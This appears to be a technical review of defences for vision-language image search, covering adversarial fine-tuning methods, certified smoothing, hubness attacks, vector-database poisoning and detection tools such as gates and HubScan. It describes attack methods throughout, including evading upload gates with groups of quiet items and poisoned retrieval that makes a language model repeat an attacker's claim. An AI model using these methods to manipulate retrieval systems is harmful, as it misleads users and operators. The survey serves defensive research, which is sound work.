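FARE, from 2024, uses no text at all. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, write its loss as

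‖f_θ(x + δ) − f_0(x)‖²

where f_0 is the original encoder, whose weights stay fixed. The new encoder has to give the attacked picture nearly the same embedding that the original gave the clean one. This offers some protection for every possible text. If all embeddings have length 1 and a picture's embedding moves by a distance d, its similarity to any text changes by at most d.

PMG-AFT, also from 2024, keeps TeCoA's class names but adds a penalty when the model's predictions drift from those of the original model. Other methods use captions. QT-AFT, introduced in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025), attacks each training picture by moving it away from a detailed caption. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines captions with a FARE-style penalty, but reports tests on classification,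 captioning and question answering rather than search.

These methods all train only the image encoder. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, trained the image and text encoders with MMCoA, which matches attacked pictures to clean texts and attacked texts to clean pictures. On ImageNet, with changes to the picture limited to 1/255 and one word changed in the text, accuracy was 1.80% for unprotected CLIP, 11.96% for TeCoA and 30.02% for MMCoA.

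Training the text encoder this way has a drawback for search. The text attack mostly replaces the class name, so the encoder learns to treat the new word as if it meant the same as the original. But a shopper who types "blue bicycle" instead of "red bicycle" wants different results. Attackers can rarely edit other people's queries, so most operators have more to gain from hardening the image encoder alone.

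### Why class names may not be enough for search

A class name covers only a small part of what people search for. A photograph of a brown dog asleep on a red sofa has many correct captions, some about the sofa. A perturbation can make the encoder match the photograph less closely to "red sofa" while still matching it to "dog". Training on class names hardly penalises that, so the encoder may stay vulnerable to it. In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2026) address this problem with a training method that attacks both the picture and the text and gives each picture several captions. They found that the extra pairs help most if they are varied, the captions match their pictures well, and the pairs resemble the original data.

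Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, measured how narrowly a penalty based on class names protects CLIP's embeddings. The penalty keeps the model's predictions over ImageNet's 1,000 class names close to the original ones. The embeddings in this test had 512 numbers, so they could move in 512 independent directions. For a typical picture, the penalty was about as concentrated as one that protected only 13 of those directions. A penalty like FARE's protects all 512 equally.

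Captioning tests support this explanation. Cui and colleagues trained several image encoders on ImageNet and put each into LLaVA without further training. Under attack, LLaVA's captions for COCO pictures had a CIDEr score of 40.41 with TeCoA's encoder and 70.05 with FARE's. Cui and colleagues' own method scored 73.47 even though it trains on class names, as TeCoA does, because it adds a penalty for moving away from the original embeddings. Class names therefore seem to do little harm as long as something else preserves what the encoder had already learned.

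### TRAG on image search

That method is called TRAG, and the paper, published in October 2026, has the most useful results for search. FARE penalises all movement of an embedding equally, while TRAG penalises it more in directions that are likely to change the meaning. It finds these directions with the text encoder:

1. Before training, it takes the 1,000 ImageNet class names and calculates how each one's embedding moves when the numbers that represent its words change slightly. The directions with the most movement get the most weight.
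2. For each training picture, it combines the weights of the class names that the picture resembles most.
3. During training, it adds a penalty for moving the picture's embedding away from the original, using those weights.

For example, a movement of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.04 in a direction with a weight of 4, but only 0.0025 in one with a weight of 0.25. In a test on 15 sets of labelled pictures, TRAG's embeddings were further from the originals than FARE's, yet TRAG kept 46.26% of the original model's correct answers under attack, compared with 39.70% for FARE. This suggests that the direction of the movement matters as well as its size.

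For search, Cui and colleagues trained three models on CC3M, about three million captioned web pictures, and tested them on Flickr30K and COCO without training on either. The attacker had full access to the trained model and used 20 steps of projected gradient descent, with a budget of 2/255, to make each picture match its own captions less closely. The table shows R@1 for the SigLIP model on COCO, first for image-to-text search, then for text-to-image search.

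| Training | What an attacked picture has to match | R@1 without attack | R@1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.90% / 46.26% | 0.48% / 0.24% |
| TeCoA | Its caption | 47.78% / 33.29% | 22.60% / 15.69% |
| PMG-AFT | Its caption and the original predictions | 48.76% / 33.39% | 29.86% / 20.19% |
| FARE | The original embedding | 53.10% / 39.64% | 28.00% / 22.55% |
| QT-AFT | Its caption and the original embedding | 56.86% / 42.48% | 32.38% / 24.34% |
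| TRAG | Its caption and the original embedding, weighted by direction | 59.66% / 43.38% | 37.94% / 26.90% |

Without protection, the attack almost completely destroys search, reducing R@10 from 90.38%/79.46% to 2.46%/1.54%. With TRAG, R@10 falls from 88.68%/78.24% to 71.94%/61.36%. The attack has a larger effect on the first result, where it still removes more than a third of TRAG's correct answers, leaving R@1 at 37.94%/26.90%.

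TRAG raised R@1 under attack by similar amounts on the other two models. It rose from 0.10%/0.04% to 30.96%/21.63% on CLIP ViT-B/16, and from 3.34%/1.86% to 42.20%/29.26% on CoCa, a larger model from 2022 that can also write captions.

Cui and colleagues' comparison shows that captions alone aren't enough. TeCoA used captions and performed worst both with and without an attack, while QT-AFT, which also preserved the original embeddings, beat both TeCoA and FARE. The researchers retrained every method on the same caption collection, so the comparison can't show how well training with class names works for search.

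The main gap for an operator is that this attack only pushes pictures away from their own captions, so it shows how well TRAG protects against attacks that hide a picture, but not against attacks that promote one. An encoder whose embeddings move less should also make adversarial hubs harder to build, but someone would have to test that.

The budget in this test is also small, an eighth of the 16/255 that Zhang and colleagues used to make their hubs. Training with a larger budget has limited benefit. When Cui and colleagues trained and tested TRAG at matching budgets on 16 sets of labelled pictures, average accuracy under attack fell from 44.39% at 1/255 to 22.18% at 4/255. This kind of training also doesn't address visible changes, such as a word printed across a product photograph or a sword edited into a painting, because they go far beyond the budget.

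### Attacks that also change the text

Cui and colleagues also attacked the captions by changing one word in each. The next table shows the average of R@1 and R@10 on Flickr30K for CLIP ViT-B/16 trained with TRAG. Sep-Attack alters the picture and the caption independently, while Co-Attack coordinates the two changes.

| Attack on | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.15% | 79.07% |
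| Picture only | 73.70% | 64.03% |
| Caption only | 54.20% | 42.81% |
| Both, Sep-Attack | 35.40% | 29.46% |
| Both, Co-Attack | 61.80% | 46.85% |

Changing a word in the caption did more harm than changing the picture, though some of the new captions probably no longer describe the picture correctly. TRAG can't do much about word changes because it leaves the text encoder unchanged. Co-Attack did less harm than changing the caption alone, which suggests it is a weak test of a defended model, so Sep-Attack's results are the safer guide.

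TRAG did better than the other methods in all these tests, though sometimes only slightly. Against caption changes, for example, FARE scored 53.15% for image-to-text search, about one point less than TRAG. The comparison has no results for unprotected CLIP under the three attacks that change captions, so it doesn't show how much the training helped against those attacks.

### Fusion models and grounding

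TRAG works on models that compare separate embeddings. For fusion models, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) proposed FDA in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They suspected that attacks exploit words such as "the" and "of", which fit almost any picture. FDA calculates how strongly these words attend to the picture and subtracts that from the cross-attention. They then fine-tuned the model as usual, without attacked pictures.

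The attacks altered each picture to match a particular wrong text, which is closer to what a dishonest seller wants. The attacker had full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 2/255. On BLIP, with Flickr30K, FDA cut the success rate of a strong standard attack from 63.26% to 18.96% in one search direction and from 60.08% to 13.75% in the other. R@1 without an attack fell by less than one point.

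The protection was much weaker against an adaptive attack that leaves out the function words when computing the perturbation. On BLIP, that attack still succeeded in 40.98% and 35.00% of cases, compared with 50.19% and 44.35% without the defence. On TCL, FDA made almost no difference to the attack's success rate. The paper's headline figures average the adaptive attack with weaker ones, so they overstate how well the defence would work against an informed attacker.

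Tian and colleagues also fine-tuned these models with TeCoA and FARE. BLIP lost 7 to 10 points of R@1, and at a perturbation budget of 4/255 most attacks succeeded slightly more often than before. However, they had kept the training light to limit the loss of accuracy, using a budget of 1/255 and a single pass over the data for BLIP. Light adversarial fine-tuning can therefore be worse than none on a fusion model, but this experiment doesn't show what heavier training would do.

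In a grounding test with ALBEF on RefCOCO+, FDA cut the success rate of targeted attacks by about 90%, but those attacks had succeeded in only 4% to 12% of cases without it. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed within a percentage point of the original. These results are weak evidence of how well FDA would protect detectors such as Grounding DINO or agents that operate a screen.

### Larger models

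CoCa, the largest model in Cui and colleagues' search tests, is older and much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter embedding model that Alibaba released in 2026, so TRAG's results may not hold for encoders of that size and design.

A company that trains an encoder from scratch can use attacked pictures from the beginning. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) did this with CLIP's training method because short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet had made models perform much worse on ordinary pictures. It reports that the resulting model kept CLIP's ability to handle new tasks and was much more robust to attacks, as were chat models built on it.

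*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) supports large-scale training on attacked image-text pairs. An encoder trained for robustness on images alone performed poorly in a chat model, with or without an attack. Training the whole chat model on attacked inputs could make results worse if its encoder was fragile. The tests covered only captioning and question answering, but they give companies some reason to harden the encoder first, using image-text pairs.

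### Robust prompts

Some methods leave both encoders unchanged and train only a prompt, a short series of learned inputs placed before the text. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) describes two. APT learns a prompt that keeps classification accurate under attack, and AdvPT learns one whose text embeddings match the embeddings of attacked images.

This approach is attractive for a search product because the image embeddings in the index stay valid. But the altered picture's embedding also stays where the attacker put it, because only the query embeddings change. An attacker who learns the prompt can alter pictures to match the new query embeddings. A prompt trained with a fixed list of class names may also work poorly for shoppers' queries, and Fu and Zhang report only classification results.

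### Certified guarantees

Adversarial fine-tuning gives no guarantee, because projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation. Randomized smoothing does give one. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

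With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a small picture by 2/255 has a length of 3.04, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Covering it at the same p would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.31, which is more than the range from black to white and would leave hardly anything of the picture.

The method is also slow because it needs many encoder passes per picture. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with little loss. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) instead saves work by reusing the guarantees for known class prompts when a user adds a similar prompt.

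Neither method certifies a ranking. Certifying one would be harder, because a picture's rank depends on every other picture in the gallery and can change with each new upload. A guarantee would have to cover the smallest gap between neighbouring results, which may be tiny in a large gallery.

### Does robust training blur small differences?

Search often depends on small differences, such as which of two nearly identical mugs has the blue handle. Critics can object that robust training teaches an encoder to ignore these differences.

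In principle, an encoder can resist attacks and still tell similar objects apart. The training only covers changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, and photographs of two different mugs differ by much more than that. But an encoder may distinguish similar objects by faint textures that an attacker can imitate. Robust training then has to make it rely less on those textures, even though they are useful on ordinary pictures.

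The COCO results fit a mild version of the objection. On ordinary pictures, TRAG lowered SigLIP's R@1 by about 6% to 7% of its original value but its R@10 by less than 2%. The right result was still in the top ten almost as often as before, but it ranked first less frequently. On CLIP, text-to-image R@1 rose from 33.32% to 35.77%. Training on captions probably improved search by itself and hid some of the accuracy lost to training against attacks. Cui and colleagues didn't report a CLIP model trained on the same captions without attacks, which would have separated the two effects.

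COCO's captions describe everyday scenes, so they don't test very fine distinctions, but Cui and colleagues' classification tests do. The table shows CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy on unaltered pictures after training on ImageNet with TRAG at three budgets.

| Test pictures | No robust training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten everyday categories (STL-10) | 97.28% | 96.79% | 95.69% | 94.34% |
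| 101 kinds of object (Caltech-101) | 88.71% | 88.96% | 87.49% | 85.85% |
| 37 breeds of cat and dog | 87.33% | 86.51% | 84.20% | 82.04% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 66.15% | 58.02% | 49.93% | 43.67% |
| 196 models of car | 58.62% | 50.78% | 45.29% | 40.69% |
| 101 dishes | 83.51% | 73.09% | 62.78% | 54.34% |

The encoder could still recognise everyday objects but lost much of its ability to distinguish between types of flowers, cars and dishes. Part of the drop from the first column to the second may come from the training data. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered average accuracy across 15 datasets from 63.05% to 54.18%, about as much as adversarial fine-tuning did. However, the three TRAG models used the same data and differed only in their budget. As the budget rose from 1/255 to 3/255, accuracy fell by 10 points for cars and 19 for dishes, but by only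 about 2 for everyday categories. The objection is therefore largely right for fine distinctions.

Cats and dogs are an exception. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so the encoder was still trained to tell breeds apart. A shop that trains on its own products, with captions that name the details customers search for, may therefore lose less than these figures suggest. It should measure the loss on pairs of similar products, because average search quality can hide it.

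An operator can also adjust the trade-off. When Cui and colleagues increased the weight of TRAG's penalty for moving away from the original embeddings, accuracy on ordinary pictures rose and accuracy under attack fell.

### The cost of training and switching

A small encoder can be trained to resist attacks in a few hours. Cui and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with TRAG in 4.11 hours on two consumer graphics cards, after 6.25 minutes of preparation. FARE took 3.02 hours and PMG-AFT took 6.15. TRAG takes five attack steps before each update, and each requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly six times as much computation as normal fine-tuning on the same data. This increase matters far more for a model with billions of parameters. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) reduces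 the resources needed by training a small set of added weights instead of the full encoder, and uses search between images and text as its main test.

Switching to the new encoder can be more work than training it, because the index still holds embeddings from the old one. Cui and colleagues compared the old and new embeddings of the same unaltered picture and found an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with TRAG, 0.92 with FARE and 0.70 with AGFT, another recent method. If a shopper searched with a picture, the product would compare its new embedding with old ones in the index, so even an exact copy would no longer score 1. The minimum scores for flagging duplicates and for showing a result would also need new values.

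Text search is easier to update gradually if the text encoder hasn't changed, because queries keep their old embeddings and still work with the old index. An altered picture keeps its advantage until the new encoder has processed it, so the operator can start with the riskiest pictures, such as recent uploads from new sellers. During the change, some pictures may rank too high or too low merely because the two encoders give slightly different scores, so the operator should compare their scores on the same pictures beforehand. With a method like MMCoA, which also changes the text encoder, the operator would have to build a complete second index before switching.

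If one graphics card could encode 1,000 pictures per second, it could re-embed Wayfair's 200 million images in about 56 hours, which a large company can easily afford. Updating the systems that use the embeddings may cost more. At a company like Pinterest, where other models use the embeddings to rank results, engineers might have to retrain and test those models too.

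## Screening uploads, queries and the index

An operator who can't retrain the encoder can still check the pictures that pass through it. The system can check a picture when it arrives, when its embedding enters the index, during a scan of the whole index, and when a search ranks the picture. It can inspect the pixels on arrival, but it has no real query to compare them with until ranking, when the check must finish in a fraction of a second.

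### Compressing or blurring uploads

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mix of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 10 and a perturbation raises one pattern's strength from 0 to 4, compression rounds it back to 0, which removes that part of the perturbation. Blurring weakens fine patterns by averaging neighbouring pixels.

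An attacker who expects compression can raise the strength to 6, which rounds to 10, so compression makes the change larger. RAO already averages its calculation over random crops and resizing, and the attacker can add filters that the operator might use, such as JPEG at several quality settings, so he doesn't have to work this out for each pattern. Rounding has no useful gradient, since a tiny change usually rounds to the same value, so he calculates the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, which is often accurate enough. It may not help much if the operator picks a random filter for each upload, because this perturbation works on average across all of them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, optimising over noisy and resized copies was enough for most altered images to survive compression.

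Filters also make ordinary search less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression, blur, colour changes, flips, shifts and perspective changes on COCO, and report that R@1 without an attack fell by 14.1% on average. They don't say whether the drop is relative, but they probably mean percentage points, because elsewhere in their evaluation of defences they write "5.7%" for a fall from 28.6% to 22.9%. In that case, the average R@1 of their four encoders fell from 36.0% to 21.9%. If the drop is relative, R@1 fell only to 30.9%.

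Neither reading is a good guide to how much JPEG compression alone lowers accuracy. Tilting and recolouring may account for much of the loss, and few operators would do either to every picture. In Ran and Zhao's tests on screenshots, JPEG compression lowered accuracy by less than five points.

### Purifying embeddings

Other methods try to undo the perturbation's effect on the embedding. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) makes several altered copies of a picture and measures how each alteration moves its embedding. If the movements point in similar directions, the method shifts the picture's embedding in that shared direction to try to restore the original meaning.

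*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) shifts or resizes a picture slightly and corrects it only if the predicted class probabilities change noticeably, since they barely change in an unaltered picture. It then uses noisy copies of the picture, whose average embedding guides the correction. To choose how much noise to add to the copies, it compares how far the picture's embedding moves under weak and strong noise, and adds more when the relative increase is larger.

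These methods can work well in classification, but results vary between datasets. Fu and Zhang compared several on CLIP ViT-B/32 at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The best, COLA, correctly identified the breed in 77.2% of attacked cat and dog pictures, compared with 1.0% for unprotected CLIP, and lost no accuracy on ordinary pictures. On attacked pictures of aircraft, it identified the model correctly only 15.6% of the time. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), a method called TTC reached 35.8% accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures but 7.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories.

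All these figures are for classification, and some of the methods would need changes before a search engine could use them. COLA moves an attacked picture's embedding towards the texts of the possible class names, and *ReACT-CLIP* needs class probabilities, but a shop has no fixed list of everything its customers might type. ATAC works on the embedding itself, so it looks easier to adapt. Su and Balogh also report that ATAC has "nontrivial robustness against adaptive attacks", though they don't claim that it stops such attacks.

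The extra computing is manageable for new uploads, because a method that encodes ten copies of each picture needs to run its ten encoder passes only once per picture. Purifying an existing gallery of 200 million pictures would take one graphics card about 23 days at 1,000 passes per second.

Purification doesn't reliably stop FAIRP, the attack that pushes useful evidence out of search results. In tests by Ju and colleagues, most of FAIRP's perturbations survived compression and blurring. Removing them completely would stop the attack, because the same source pictures didn't rank high enough to matter when inserted unaltered or with random noise. Checking automatic captions for suspicious text doesn't catch FAIRP's pictures either, because their captions are still accurate. Purification also doesn't work against printed words or the visible edits that Liang and colleagues made, because those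 attacks don't depend on small pixel changes.

### A gate before the index

A system can test a new item's ranking behaviour before anyone can find it. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, describe such a gate, published in June. It keeps a set of sample queries and, for each one, the similarity that an item needs to reach the top ten. A new item's hub score is

h = number of sample queries whose top ten it would enter / number of sample queries

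The gate holds the item for review if h exceeds a limit. The researchers tested it on 100,000 text passages with 5,571 sample queries, and set the limit at 0.07%, or about four sample queries, so that the gate would stop about 1% of ordinary passages.

At this setting the gate caught every general hub. It caught every topic hub at the strength the researchers had chosen in advance, and 92.5% of weaker ones that still reached a quarter of the searches on their topic. When the attacker had to produce text instead of an ideal embedding, the gate caught 91% on average.

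The gate added about 3.1% to the time needed to add a passage, but most of the extra work is in reviewing the passages it flags. It flagged only 1.2% of random passages but 86% of natural hubs, which are ordinary passages that happen to match many queries, so some of the most frequently retrieved material would have to wait for review. At a rate of 1.2%, a marketplace with 100,000 new listings a day would also have to review about 1,200 ordinary listings daily.

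The tests covered only text encoders, but figures from image search suggest what the gate might catch there. General hubs reached the top ten for nearly all COCO captions, so almost any limit would stop them. Hubs for a single word reached the top ten for only 0.7% of captions. In a gallery of 5,000 images, the average photograph reaches the top ten for 0.2% of captions, and a popular one for many more, so a limit low enough to stop single-word hubs would probably also stop many legitimate images.

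### Groups of quiet uploads

An attacker can evade the gate by uploading several items that each match only a few queries. Pathak and Sharma (2026) tested this against their own gate in *Coverage Is Not Containment*. They placed ten items close to a single target query, and these took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places. The gate admitted 99% of the items. In a full system, the language model repeated the attacker's claim for 88% of the target queries.

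Examining uploads as a group didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained a classifier on the similarities within each group and the group's position relative to the sample queries. When set to flag 1% of honest groups, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks. It flagged honest uploads on equally unusual subjects almost as often (3.8%).

They also prove a limit for any check that sees only the new embeddings and the sample queries:

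share of attacks caught ≤ share of honest groups flagged + D

D measures how much the distribution of attack groups differs from that of honest groups, from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If D is 0.03 and the operator accepts 1% false alarms, no such check can catch more than 4% of attacks. The evidence that D is small comes from the experiments, not the proof.

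The limit may matter less for altered pictures, because it doesn't apply to checks that use evidence beyond the embedding. A passage written to match a query really is about that query, but a perturbed picture of a scooter still looks like a scooter, so a second encoder or a caption can reveal that its embedding is wrong. The limit would still apply in full to ordinary-looking pictures that an attacker chose or edited to suit the query.

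When recent uploads fill the top results for a query, the researchers' own solution checks how many different queries lead to them. Honest new pictures of a new phone will appear for many queries, while an attacker's uploads mostly appear for the one query they target. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, this check caught all the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. An attacker could respond by uploading slowly, choosing a popular query, or sending fake searches. These tests used only text.

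### Scanning the index with HubScan

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present HubScan, a free tool that Cisco released in February to find hubs already in an index. It runs thousands of sample queries and gives each item a weighted sum of several scores:

- **Frequency.** HubScan counts how often the item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to high places and close matches. It then measures how far the count lies above the median, in units of the typical deviation from the median. A few extreme hubs would distort an ordinary average but barely affect the median.
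- **Spread.** HubScan sorts the queries into n groups by meaning and calculates −Σ p log p / log n, where p is the share of the item's appearances that falls in each group. With four groups, the score is 1 if the appearances are spread evenly, 0.5 if they are split equally between two groups, and 0 if they all fall in one.
- **Stability.** HubScan adds slight noise to the queries and checks whether the item still appears.
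- **Duplicates.** HubScan looks for near-identical items, in case an attacker has uploaded many copies.

It can also count an item's appearances separately for each topic, or for queries of a different type from the item, such as text queries that return a picture.

The test used CLIP embeddings and planted ten general hubs in each of two galleries of about 5,000 pictures. With an alert budget of 0.2%, a reviewer checks the ten highest-scoring items, nine of which were hubs. At 0.4%, the reviewer checks 20 items and finds all ten hubs. Frequency and spread contributed most to detection. On one gallery, frequency alone found 80% of the hubs at the 0.2% budget, and adding spread raised this to 100%.

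The value of the stability test is less clear, because the paper describes high stability as the warning sign but says the test catches crude hubs that lose up to 68% of their appearances when the queries change slightly.

The same budget means much more work in a larger index. At 0.2%, an index of one million items produces 2,000 alerts. If it contains ten hubs and the scan finds nine, the other 1,991 alerts are false. At one minute per alert, the review takes about 33 hours, and the operator has to repeat it after every scan.

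A fixed score limit could reduce false alarms. When the researchers scanned one million ordinary web passages with HubScan, every item it flagged scored below 10, so a limit of 10 would have produced no false alarms. The hubs in their earlier tests scored 13 to 17, but those hubs came from much smaller collections, and scores depend on the collection and the sample queries. An operator should therefore plant test hubs in its own index before choosing a limit.

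Topic hubs are harder to find. In one test, the index held ten malicious topic hubs and 15 harmless general hubs. The scan could raise only ten alerts, and it found none of the malicious hubs, although they scored higher than 99.5% of the other items. At that rate, about 25 items in an index of 5,000 score higher than a typical topic hub. In an index of a million, about 5,000 would, so a scan limited to 2,000 alerts would miss it.

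When the researchers scanned only with queries on the attacker's chosen topic, they found every topic hub. An operator doesn't know which topic that is, so it would have to scan them all. With 1,000 topics and ten alerts for each, it would get 10,000 alerts.

Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from checking topics separately at their gate. Their finding is compatible with this result because HubScan's global scan ranked the topic hubs high but missed them when it ran out of alerts, whereas the gate has a score limit and no fixed number of alerts. In the text embeddings that Pathak and Sharma used, raising an item's score for one topic also tended to raise it for others, except in small, isolated subjects.

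HubScan's tests used image embeddings, but the researchers optimised the hub embeddings directly, without having to make pictures that produced them. A hub made this way can reach the highest possible average similarity to its target queries. A real picture falls short of that, so hubs made from real pictures may stand out less. The scans also used stored items and the centres of groups of items as queries. For a picture gallery, an operator should add text that customers have typed, because a hub aimed at text may look ordinary when the sample queries are all images. Habler and colleagues leave attempts to evade the scanner to future work.

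### Embeddings written straight into the database

Some attackers can write embeddings to the index without uploading a picture, for example by breaking into the database or by publishing a dataset with ready-made embeddings. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called the Black-Hole attack, in which the attacker groups the stored embeddings by similarity and inserts new ones close to the centre of each group.

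This works because the centre is close to everything in its group. If two items scatter independently around a centre, the squared distance between them is on average twice the squared distance from either one to the centre. An item at the centre is therefore often a query's nearest neighbour, and real collections have almost no items there.

In the first version of the paper, from April, the researchers added 1% malicious embeddings to collections of 100,000 text passages. These filled 58% to 95% of the top ten places in exact search, depending on the encoder and the collection. At 0.1%, they filled 19% to 31% with one encoder. For a shop with a million pictures, 1% is 10,000 new entries, which the operator should notice if it monitors how fast the index grows.

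The researchers also tried a scan much like HubScan's frequency test. It used 1% of the stored items as queries and removed every item that appeared in the results more than twice as often as the median, which was calculated only from items that appeared at least once. On two collections, this cut the share of malicious items in the top ten results from 93.66% and 80.50% to about 1%. On the third, which had more natural hubs, the share fell only from 83.15% to 31.78%. The scan removed only about 0.1% of the items in a clean collection.

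A revised version of the paper tests a less visible attack, in which the attacker computes the centres from other people's queries without access to the stored embeddings. A filter that removes items close to group centres caught 98.3% of the malicious embeddings in the original attack but only 13.5% in this one. Another filter, which examines the ten results of each search, caught 58.3%, but the attack had already displaced most of the good results. Giving a reranker more candidates didn't help much, and the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

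Re-encoding the whole collection with a new model removed all the malicious embeddings because it replaced every stored embedding. Li and colleagues think this takes too much computation to do often. That may be true for their largest collection, which has 138 million passages, but a small image encoder processing 1,000 pictures per second could encode that many pictures in less than two days. An operator could also re-encode a random sample of stored pictures with the current model and compare the results with the embeddings in the index. A large difference would show that someone had changed the stored embedding or that it never came from that picture.

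All these tests used text. In image search, the centre of the stored pictures would be a poor place for a hub, because text queries lie in a different region of the embedding space. The version that uses other people's queries avoids this problem. Attackers who can only upload pictures can't place an embedding freely, so the ordinary hub attack is the relevant one for them.

### Correcting scores at ranking time

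Querybank normalisation lowers the score of pictures that match too many sample queries. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and replaces the similarity s(q, j) between query q and picture j with

exp(β s(q, j)) / Σ_b exp(β s(b, j))

The sum runs over every query b in the bank, and β sets how strong the correction is. The system applies the correction only if the top result for the user's query also ranks high for at least one query in the bank.

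An invented example with β = 20 and a bank of 1,000 queries shows what it does:

| Picture | Similarity to the user's query | Similarity to the bank | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right photograph | 0.31 | 0.01 to all 1,000 | 0.40 |
| General hub | 0.39 | 0.39 to all 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Topic hub | 0.45 | 0.45 to one, 0.10 to the other 999 | 0.52 |

The general hub drops far below the correct photograph because it matches every query in the bank. The topic hub stays on top because only one query in the bank is about its topic. With ten such queries, its score would fall to 0.09. The defence therefore needs enough sample queries on every topic an attacker might choose.

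Zhang and colleagues measured this on image search with ImageBind and COCO. Each cell shows how often the hub ranked first, then how often it ranked in the top ten.

| Hub | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| General | 85.1% / 99.0% | 0% / 12.2% |
| One word, on queries with that word | 28.6% / 61.7% | 22.9% / 53.6% |
| One topic, on queries about it | 100% / 100% | 95.3% / 99.0% |

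The researchers give the same explanation, that queries on one topic differ too much from the typical queries in the bank. The defence even makes topic hubs harder to notice. It cut the share of all queries in which they ranked first from 8.6% to 0.1%, so few people outside the topic would see one.

Ordinary search doesn't suffer. Without an attack, R@1 rose slightly, from 48.4% to 49.9%, because the correction also lowers natural hubs.

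The main computational burden is keeping the correction up to date, because the system has to compare each new picture with the whole bank before it can correct that picture's score. If it does this once a night, a hub uploaded in the morning stays uncorrected until that night. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that updates after every upload, but say it takes too much computation for real products.

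That may be too pessimistic. Pathak and Sharma's gate makes a very similar comparison, which took 0.9 milliseconds per passage against 5,571 sample queries on a laptop. If the time grows in proportion to the number of queries, a bank of one million would take about 0.16 seconds per new picture. That is fast enough for many shops, but a bank of billions would be too slow.

A version of the defence that uses only the bank queries closest to each picture runs more than 100 times faster. With this version, general hubs ranked first for 3.3% of searches and reached the top ten for 45.2%. This is probably because it measures how well a picture matches its closest queries but ignores how many others it matches, which is the sign of a hub. Software that uses only the first result would still be fairly safe, but shoppers would often see the hub in their results. None of these attacks was designed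 to get around the defence, and the researchers expect that adaptive attacks would do better.

### Ranking with a second model

A second, unrelated encoder can check the first one's results. The system stores two embeddings for each picture, finds the best 100 matches with the first encoder, and reorders them with the second.

None of these studies directly tested this set-up against hubs, but Zhang and colleagues' transfer results on image search come close. Hubs made on other encoders ranked low on the two convolutional encoders, so a second encoder like those would probably move them towards the bottom of the shortlist. But they still ranked first for most queries on ImageBind and its close relative, so the second encoder has to differ from the first in both design and ancestry.

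*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) provides some evidence that changing the ranking signal can weaken attacks. Its system normally searches a collection of image-text pairs using both the user's picture and question. When it searched with the picture alone, one attack's retrieval rate fell from 97% to 55%, and the share of cases in which the attacker's answer appeared fell from 95% to 60%. Searching with the question alone stopped more attacks. Both changes made the system much less accurate when there was no attack, and searching with the question alone reduced accuracy the most.

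A system that uses two models resists different attacks depending on how it combines them. Requiring a picture to score well on both makes it harder to promote, but an attacker can then hide it by fooling either one. If a high score on one model is enough, pictures are harder to hide and easier to promote. An attacker who knows both models can optimise a picture against both, and a word printed in the picture will often mislead both without any optimisation. A second model also requires encoding each picture twice and storing a second index.

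### Query limits and upload records

Query limits slow down attackers who refine a picture using the target's responses, but don't stop them. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, the strongest attack on Amazon's Titan encoder would take about 18 days per picture on average from one account, but only one day from 19 accounts. Attacks that start from a good surrogate can need only a few queries, and transfer attacks need none.

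Hiding exact similarity scores may help more, because the query attacks on hubs and on Titan both relied on scores or embeddings. A marketplace can also delay indexing listings from new sellers so that they can't test many versions in an afternoon, though this annoys honest sellers. The image-text studies show how many queries an attack needs, but they don't measure how well such limits work against an attacker with several accounts.

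Records of who uploaded each picture, when, and from which account let an operator find everything else from the same source once it has caught one altered picture. They also let the operator limit how many results come from one uploader, and review popular pictures from unknown sources before those from established ones. These records don't reveal an attack by themselves.

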